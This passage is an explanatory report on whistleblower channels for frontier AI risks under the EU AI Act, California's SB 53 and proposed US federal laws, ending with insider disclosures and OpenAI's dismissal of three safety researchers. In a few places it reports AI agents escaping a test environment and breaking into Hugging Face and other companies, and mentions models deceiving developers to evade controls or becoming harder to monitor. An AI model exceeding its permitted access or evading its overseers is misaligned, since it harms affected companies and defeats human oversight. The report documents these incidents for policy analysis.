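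The argument depends on the office being secure, and the GlobaLeaks audit is a reason not to assume that it is. The regulator could limit the damage from a break-in by collecting less. It could accept only text at first, as the Guardian does, and ask for files once an official has read the tip and decided they are necessary. A cap on file sizes would keep out the weights of the largest models (the files that contain what a model has learned), which take up hundreds of gigabytes, but it would not keep out a page of laboratory instructions. For those, the form could tell sources not to copy the dangerous material, but to describe it and say where the company keeps it.

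That would be enough for a regulator that can demand the original from the company. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power, so it might need the source to send the exact prompts that produced the dangerous answer. If its staff had access to the model, they could reproduce the answer on their own secure computers, and the source would not have to send it.

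## The European AI Office's whistleblower tool

Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents, so a source may only need to tell it which ones to request. The office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened its whistleblower tool in late November 2025. In *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), AIWI welcomed the tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. The group had advised the office on the tool's policies, so its praise isn't entirely independent.

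### Who can report, and what happens next

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, the AI Act's term for a company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. An outside tester hired by a developer to evaluate a model should therefore qualify. A customer who gets an alarming answer from a chatbot, or an academic who spots a gap in a published safety report, probably doesn't qualify.

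Insiders can report suspected breaches of the Act's rules on general-purpose models, high-risk systems, transparency and prohibited practices, according to a guide from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. They can also report practices that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. They may write in any official EU language and attach documents.

A source can stay anonymous and return to a secure inbox to read updates and answer officials' questions. The AI Office has committed itself to a timetable:

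- within seven working days, it confirms that the report has arrived;
- within 14 working days, it tells the source whether it has the authority to handle the case;
- within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it explains what it has done about the report.

An anonymous caller to the FAA's hotline who leaves no contact details gets none of this. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports made through the AI Office's tool, and they need the source's consent before sharing identifying information with a third party.

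### Complaints that require a name

The AI Office also has two complaints channels, and neither accepts anonymous submissions. One is open to the public under Article 85 of the AI Act. The other is for companies that build their own AI systems on another company's model (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

| Channel | Who can use it | Subject | Name required |
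|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Models, and the AI systems that the office supervises | No |
| Article 85 complaint | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the office supervises, but not the model rules in Articles 53 to 55 | Yes |
| Article 89(2) complaint | Companies that build on someone else's model | The model rules in Articles 53 to 55 | Yes |

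Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. None of the three channels covers an independent researcher who suspects that a company has skipped one of these evaluations. She isn't an insider or a business customer, and the public complaint form excludes Article 55. She could still write to the office, but it would not have to treat her letter as a formal complaint.

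A small company that depends on a developer's model may not want to sign a complaint against its supplier. One of its engineers might be able to use the whistleblower tool instead, since AIWI reads the eligibility rules as covering anyone who learned the information through work. However, if a business customer's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the customer's views before closing the proceedings without a decision against the developer. A whistleblower receives feedback but has no equivalent right.

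### When legal protection began

For the tool's first eight months, sources had to rely mainly on confidentiality. The Commission warned them that the law did not yet protect them from employer retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* reported.

Some sources may have been protected before August 2026, because EU law already covered certain reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security. AIWI argued that every report of an AI Act breach should have qualified, since the Act is itself a product safety law. Relying on this argument would have been risky, because the Commission's position was that protection would not apply automatically.

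Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive sets minimum standards that national laws must meet, so sources in Paris and Dublin may have somewhat different remedies. According to AIWI, sources need only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and might show a breach, not proof of a violation.

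The law therefore protects fewer kinds of reports than the tool accepts. An employee who reported a danger that broke no rule could find it harder to claim protection than one who reported that a required evaluation had been skipped.

An anonymous source needs this protection only if her employer identifies her. Before sending anything, she should ask a lawyer whether the Directive and the national law implementing it would still cover her if that happened.

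The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 87, the office's powers over general-purpose models or the date on which they began. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which may have led some people to think that the other dates had moved too. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also concluded in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that the enforcement powers were unchanged.

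### Following a tip about an omitted evaluation

Suppose a researcher in the Paris office of an American developer knows that her company ran six biology evaluations on its newest model. The model failed the sixth, and the company told the AI Office only about the other five. On 7 September 2026 she reports this through the tool, giving the sixth evaluation's internal name and the week it ran.

She should get an acknowledgement by 16 September and know by 25 September whether the office can handle the case. Feedback would be due in early December, or in March 2027 if officials considered the case exceptional.

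Her tip concerns a new model, which matters because the office's powers over new models began on 2 August 2026. Its powers over models on the market before August 2025 begin in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

Officials could begin under Article 91, which lets them request documents and information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they sent their first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for the most advanced models. If they now asked for the results of every biology evaluation, including abandoned runs, the company might think they were following up on those requests rather than responding to a tip.

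If the company produced the sixth result, officials could compare it with the earlier report. If it listed only five tests again, it would take a greater risk, because the Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers. But officials would then have two conflicting accounts and no document to show which was correct.

They could next evaluate the model themselves under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and source code, and to anything else that the company's own employees can use. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what officials do with the model. This is meant to protect the evaluation, but it would also help the researcher, because her managers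 could not see from the logs that officials were running the sixth test.

A second failure would not prove that the company had known about the first, so officials would still need its records.

The office may struggle to do many such evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, several campaign groups and researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for more capacity to verify those declarations (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A tip that identifies a doubtful declaration could save such a small team a lot of work.

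Article 93 lets the Commission tell the company to add safeguards against biological misuse, or to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls in September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, but only for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, which means the evidence must appear to show one before the company has answered in full. The missing test result might meet that standard, but an unsigned report hardly would.

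Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, up to 3 per cent of that turnover. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each step in the investigation restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. A researcher who reports only after leaving the company may therefore still be in time for the Commission to impose a fine.

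### When the company sees the file

Proceedings to fine the company could put the researcher at more risk than any earlier stage. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, it must give the company access to its file on request. Normally, a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the company can read every document on the file unredacted, except the authorities' confidential and internal papers. They may not share the contents with the company.

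Under the regulation, people who volunteered documents for the proceedings have agreed to this access. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm to the person who supplied it outweighs its importance to the company's defence. It can also ask the supplier to mark confidential passages, and if they don't respond, it may treat the document as containing none. A whistleblower who has stopped checking their inbox could miss that request.

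The regulation doesn't mention whistleblowers, so it is unclear how officials would reconcile its rules with the tool's promise to seek consent before sharing identifying information. They could avoid most of the problem by using a tip only as a lead and building the case on the company's own records. An anonymous file would be awkward to use as evidence anyway, because the regulation requires a qualified electronic signature on documents sent digitally, and a whistleblower can't provide one without identifying herself.

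Officials have stronger ways to obtain records when a tip concerns an AI system, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model. The Digital Omnibus added Article 75a, which lets them inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and order it to keep data. These powers do not extend to the duties in Articles 53 to 55. Officials would therefore have a clearer power to stop the researcher's company from deleting the log of the sixth test if her tip were about the chatbot.

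### No record to judge yet

The European Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received, and no public case is known to have started with one, so the tool's results cannot yet be judged. An inquiry that began with a tip in August might well be unfinished, and officials would have good reason to keep the tip secret even after the inquiry ended.

Publicly known enforcement followed incidents that were already in the news. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. According to Uuk, the Commission asked the two companies in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how safety practices had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. An employee could help officials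 check the answers, especially the number of incidents.

The Commission took anonymous tips about cartels and online platforms before it took them about AI. Figures from those channels would help estimate how many reports to expect and how many might lead to a case, but AIWI compares only the rules. It considers the AI tool stronger than the channel for the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's laws on large online platforms, because the AI Office voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities. Those standards may encourage people to report, but AIWI's comparison doesn't show whether anyone has.

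### Staff outside the EU

Many of the people with the most useful information work in California. They can use the tool, but the Directive protects only employees whose contracts come under EU law, as Kodama and Chen explain. The researcher in Paris probably has such a contract. A colleague in San Francisco who saw the same test result would have to rely on anonymity and American law.

AIWI points out that the SEC also accepts tips from abroad, and that people outside the United States received 20 per cent of its whistleblower awards in 2021. This is weak evidence that Americans will report to the AI Office, because the SEC's foreign sources could hope for a large payment and the AI Office pays nothing.

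OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Meta has not signed the code. The signatories have committed not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks acquired through work for the company, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it. The wording isn't limited to staff in Europe, so the commitment may reach further than the law. But the companies made it to the regulator, so an employee in San Francisco might not be able to enforce it in court.

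The Act might also not cover what a whistleblower wants to report. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the tip concerned an unreleased model, the AI Office might reply within 14 working days that it could not take the case. Constantin notes that lawyers already disagree about how far the Act applies to the agent incidents.

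Any source also has to trust three officials she has never met. AIWI says it cannot verify the tool's protections in practice and recommends that insiders speak to a lawyer before using it. In AIWI's survey, one employee of a frontier developer wanted a channel where people could be sure that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". The AI Office can give that assurance more easily to the researcher in Paris than to her colleague in San Francisco, whose non-disclosure agreement comes under American law.

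## Reporting channels in California and other American law

SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in September 2025, lets some insiders report dangers to the state's Attorney General. It also requires large companies to run an anonymous internal channel, and it requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of serious incidents from anyone. Each route has different rules, and an employee who picks the wrong one may lose legal protection.

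### Who can report to the Attorney General

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known developers above the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was large, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI.

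The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds protection for "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Their employer may not punish them for a disclosure, or forbid it by contract, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk.

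A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
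- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the definition, and that hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. A cyberattack that a person directed would not count under the second heading, however large. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so this rule would not protect an engineer who feared a lawful military use of her company's model.

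A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. She also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The law probably means California's, because it requires the same official to report to the state legislature.

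If the company dismisses her, she first has to show that her disclosure contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This should make retaliation easier to prove, and a court can grant her temporary relief while the case continues. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would hardly deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

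The Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties and seek documents through the court. The law doesn't give the office power to inspect a company or demand a test log, though other state laws may give it investigative powers. LawAI doubts that the office has a clear mandate to act if a tip reveals a grave danger but no violation.

Employees can also call the Attorney General's general whistleblower hotline. LawAI objects that the law requires neither anonymity nor confidentiality when people report to the state. That objection may not fully apply to the hotline, because the older statute that created it appears to require confidentiality during the initial review of a call. However, the Attorney General may forward an employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security,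 but SB 53 doesn't list the employee's identity among the things to consider. An employee worried about being identified could leave out her name, though she should keep proof that she sent the report in case her employer identifies her anyway.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large developer must run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must give the employee monthly updates on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. The developer needs a two-way anonymous channel to update someone whose name it doesn't know, such as the one GlobaLeaks gives its sources through numbered receipts.

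At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. The exception doesn't cover managers below that level. Boeing gave Sam Mohawk's internal report to the managers he was complaining about, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid an AI company from doing the same. A court might find such a process unreasonable, but the law doesn't define "reasonable".

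LawAI notes that companies aren't expressly barred from trying to identify the sender of a report. If only covered employees can use the channel, the company already knows the sender belongs to a fairly small group.

An employee may use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who honestly reported a suspicion based on weak evidence could therefore have no claim under this part of the law if the company identified and dismissed her.

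SB 53 doesn't require companies to send these internal reports to the state. An investigator who can demand documents could ask for them and might learn that directors had known about a problem for months.

### The Office of Emergency Services portal

Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES. A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved a model in internal use. The law neither requires the sender's name nor guarantees anonymity. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, Cal OES invites people to "confidentially submit" reports through an online portal. Someone who wants to stay anonymous can check whether the form requires contact details before entering anything.

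Cal OES must review the reports that developers send, but it only "may" review those from the public, so it could lawfully leave an insider's warning unread.

The definition of a critical safety incident also excludes most near misses. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the incident may not have qualified unless it fell into the fourth category.

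SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to certain recipients, but Cal OES is not one of them. As LawAI explains, older California law would still protect an employee who reported a violation to Cal OES, because it is a government agency. But a safety researcher who told Cal OES about a danger that broke no law might not be protected, even though she would be if she told the Attorney General.

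In practice, Cal OES can do little more than receive reports and pass them to other parts of government, because SB 53 gives it no clear power to inspect companies or make them change what they are doing.

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES and the Attorney General must each send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's list of required agency reports, confirms that date for the first Cal OES report. The Cal OES report will cover critical safety incidents, while the Attorney General's will cover disclosures by covered employees and must omit anything that would compromise their confidentiality.

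Outsiders will depend on these summaries, because SB 53 exempts the original reports from the state's public records law. Even the copies that lawmakers receive may be redacted to protect trade secrets, CalMatters (2025) reported. Each annual report will also cover only what the agency has reviewed, so Cal OES would not have to mention tips from the public that it ignored.

### The dispute over who is covered

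Earlier versions of the bill protected more people. One analysis for the California Legislature described protections for "employees and contractors of large developers", and a later one listed "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes. San Francisco Public Press traced the narrowing to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, which also excluded board members and employees outside safety roles. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the outlet that he could not recall the details.

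The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but said the narrower definition concerned it. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk was large enough.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the exposure of trade secrets. In his view, protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the law unfairly against the companies.

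SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger before it causes any harm, provided she has reasonable cause for her belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. San Francisco Public Press went too far in concluding that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, unless they accurately predict a catastrophe. The requirement of death or injury comes from the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what companies must report and helps determine which employees are covered.

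Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code gives some protection to employees outside the covered group. It applies to employees in every industry who report to a government agency or a manager what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves that right. It also prohibits large developers from breaking their own safety frameworks, so an accountant at such a company can now report a breach with legal protection. *More on SB 53*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argued that California already had significant protections for whistleblowers and that the bill's additions would have "serious side-effects".

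Together, the two laws leave the following gaps:

| Person | Reporting a violation of SB 53 | Reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected by either law |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Generally not protected by either law | Generally not protected by either law |

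Nobody yet knows how many employees count as "covered employees" under California's Labor Code. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because the code's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model that leads to a loss of property. A narrow reading might cover only the few people who manage catastrophic risks. An employee may have to decide whether to report before any court has ruled on who is covered.

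The exclusion of contractors could soon matter more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors may see failed tests and missing records, but SB 53's retaliation rules would probably not protect them if a developer cancelled their contract in response to a report.

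### Dangers that no law forbids

Suppose a large developer tests a model's biological abilities, publishes the results honestly and follows its safety framework before release. An engineer on another team then finds a simple way around the model's safeguards and thinks it could help someone build a weapon. She can't point to a law the company has broken, so section 1102.5 doesn't protect her warning. If she isn't a covered employee, SB 53 doesn't either.

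Employees of AI companies made this point in a 2024 open letter, which LawAI quotes: "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". Lawmakers tend to write safety rules for dangers they already know about, but an AI researcher may be among the first to see a new one. A rule that protects only reports of violations would not protect her until lawmakers had regulated the danger, when her warning might be less useful.

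Sayidali and colleagues consider an employee who had foreseen that OpenAI's model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face. Under SB 53, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. They prefer the test in federal law for government employees, which requires a "substantial and specific danger." Courts have not limited that test to catastrophes.

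New York already uses that test. Its RAISE Act regulates frontier developers, but San Francisco Public Press reports that the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect their staff. That law covers employees who reasonably believe that something poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, it also covers contractors, and significant harm to one person is enough to meet the test.

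The general law is also the starting point for employees in Illinois. Since January 2025, the state's Whistleblower Act has covered good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An engineer there could therefore have a claim even if SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, added nothing for insiders. Neither state's general whistleblower law gives the agency that receives a report any new power to inspect an AI company.

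### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply a similar test across the country. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three kinds of problem if they reasonably believed it existed:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
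- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

Whistleblowers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a manager. Those who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. If they won, they would get their jobs back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that included their legal costs. An employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or to force whistleblowers into private arbitration first.

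The bill would not create a tip line, a rule on anonymity or a reward like the SEC's. An employee could send an anonymous tip and seek the bill's protection if her employer identified her. She could not bring a retaliation claim anonymously, because the bill uses the complaint procedure from the airline whistleblower law, under which the Labor Department notifies the employer.

The bill also would not give any agency new powers to investigate. Congressional committees may be among the more useful recipients of disclosures because they can already issue subpoenas. An agency without authority over AI developers could do little with the same information.

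Three Republican senators, including Chuck Grassley, and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Twenty-two organisations, including the National Whistleblower Center, sent a letter supporting the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

AIWI supports it but warns that it might not protect employees who report violations of state AI law, so a Californian who told a federal agency that her company had broken SB 53 might have to rely on California's protections. AIWI has also proposed protecting people who go public after other channels have failed, or when a danger is imminent and serious.

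Companies could object that the bill covers too much. Its definition of AI includes machine learning in general, and its definition of an employer includes almost any business that pays workers. A dispute over a shop's customer-service software could therefore fall under the bill if an employee reasonably believed there was a violation of federal law. The concern about trade secrets that companies have in California would also be greater under this bill, since contractors could take information to any member of Congress. One answer is that the bill protects only "lawful" acts and doesn't authorise people to publish what they know, but a company might still worry about how carefully a congressional office would store its test results.

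On 5 June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill's referral to committee in May 2025 as the latest action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment would become law only if the final text included it.

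An insider in December 2026 would need to check whether either version has been enacted before relying on it for protection. If Congress doesn't pass the original bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Federal bills that would create a regulator

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released in June 2026, also includes whistleblower protections. It would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could override the states' frontier laws. A Californian might then gain federal protection but lose the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires.

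Three newer proposals would leave stronger state laws in place: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

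All three focus mainly on evaluations, so an insider would need to check the final text of each for a protected way to send tips. But a regulator that could test models could do more with a tip than Cal OES can, even if the law that created it never mentioned whistleblowers. The MONITOR Act, for example, would require approval before a model's release, so officials who learned of an omitted test could ask for the result before deciding whether to approve the model.

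The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who received a tip about an omitted test could ask for the test's results as part of their ordinary work, and the company might never learn that anyone had reported the omission.

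## Disclosures from inside frontier AI companies

Neither the European AI Office nor California appears to have published anything yet about the tips it has received. Most of what outsiders have learned from staff at frontier developers has come from open letters, resignations and news stories with unnamed sources. Regulators can read the same material as the public, but they may also be able to demand the records behind it.

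### The 2024 disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI's exit terms made departing employees choose between their vested equity and their freedom to criticise the company. The terms relied on a line in the paperwork that staff signed when they joined. OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, a kind of equity that they could sell only in sales the company organised, and many received more of their pay in units than in salary. According to accounts that circulated in May 2024, departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release, or the company would cancel their units.

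Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his equity. OpenAI's later promise not to enforce the agreement's terms should have protected his equity too, but former staff still depended on the company for a chance to sell theirs.

The source who gave reporters the paperwork was hard to identify because many departing employees had received similar documents. Reporters could also read the terms themselves, so they didn't have to rely on the source's account.

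In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about the risks their employers were creating, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The signatories asked AI companies for a "verifiably anonymous" process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Employees have to trust a company's claim that its own hotline is anonymous. If the hotline ran on open-source software such as SecureDrop, an outside expert could at least inspect the code.

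Platformer complained that the letter's signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. People bound by confidentiality agreements can hardly give details in public, but a regulator would have found little in the letter to investigate except the agreements themselves.

The letter had no legal force. California's SB 53 has since met part of the letter's request by requiring an anonymous internal channel, but its reports go only to the company.

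In a complaint to the SEC that became public in July 2024, insiders alleged that OpenAI's agreements were so restrictive that staff appeared to need permission before taking concerns to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and in October it published its policy on raising concerns, Transformer reported. SEC staff could test the allegation by comparing the agreements with the rule against obstructing whistleblowers. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the agreements, but it closes many matters without explanation, so its silence doesn't show whether the complaint was right.

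### AIWI's database of anonymous cases

AIWI's online database, *Anonymous Sources*, includes later disclosures. AIWI tracked 30 "selected" anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as related to AI safety. It does not explain how it selected the cases. AIWI also campaigns for whistleblower protection and helps insiders find advice, so it has some reason to favour cases in which speaking up achieved something.

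Of the 16 cases, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. Some rest on a single source, and one rests on more than 30 people. Not all the sources worked for AI companies; a former Pentagon contracting official questioned how xAI had won a $200 million contract. AIWI uses "safety" loosely, since one case is about slow progress on OpenAI's Stargate data centres.

AIWI found that most cases reached the public mainly through the press, probably in large part because of how AIWI collected them. Its entries cite news articles, so the database would miss a tip that a regulator such as the European AI Office kept secret. AIWI also reports that anonymous disclosures in one year outnumbered the named cases it had documented across nearly a decade. That may be a real change, or AIWI may have followed the news more closely in the later period.

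Some disclosures gave officials something definite to check. In August 2025, an anonymous Meta employee exposed an internal policy document of about 200 pages that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was real, so nobody needed to know who the source was. The company revised the document, the attorneys general of 44 states wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

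In another case, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for sexual images of children. AIWI adds that xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such material. The centre could confirm this from its own records without asking the company or the workers.

The closest case to an omitted safety test dates from April 2025. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. AIWI records that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, corroborated the story. A regulator could check both claims against test schedules and model file identifiers.

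AIWI's list of consequences includes a French police raid on xAI's offices, which came days after the Washington Post published former employees' accounts in February 2026. Police may well have planned the raid before the article appeared, so the timing is weak evidence that the leak caused it.

The database also includes an unnamed person's account of how OpenAI tried to identify the sources of leaks. According to that person, the company's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal Slack messages, emails and documents. Staff gave it news articles, and it compared the text with internal messages to find out who had access to the leaked information.

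### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October 2026, none of whom was known to have sent an anonymous tip. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager on the safety team.

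OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it did not disclose the violations or link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

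The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each describes a different problem:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
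- Wang said the company cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He said he had coordinated with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

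They also denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about OpenAI's Astra model.

A further explanation surfaced later that month. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal conversations with Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research at the time, used a setting that erases messages automatically. If so, the setting may have deleted messages that could have supported either side.

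OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether it was right to dismiss them. The accounts clearly conflict on at least one point. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that it was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. Dated copies of those rules would show who is right. METR should have some of Korbak's messages, and the IT department's records should show when Wang asked to lose her access and when she reported the email.

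AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, saw the dismissals as an argument against letting companies regulate themselves. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which he wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, notes that Sam Altman had praised the idea of giving evaluators "employee-like access" less than three weeks earlier. It also notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced it. The piece is an opinion article by supporters of whistleblowers, but an official could check the order of events from published statements.

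Korbak's contact with METR was about as open as contact with an outsider can be, because OpenAI itself had brought METR in. But METR is not a regulator, and SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. The researchers warned that their dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, some staff may turn to anonymous channels and others may say nothing.

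Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions, including whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, and asked for answers by 13 November. Members who write on their own account can't compel a company to reply.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

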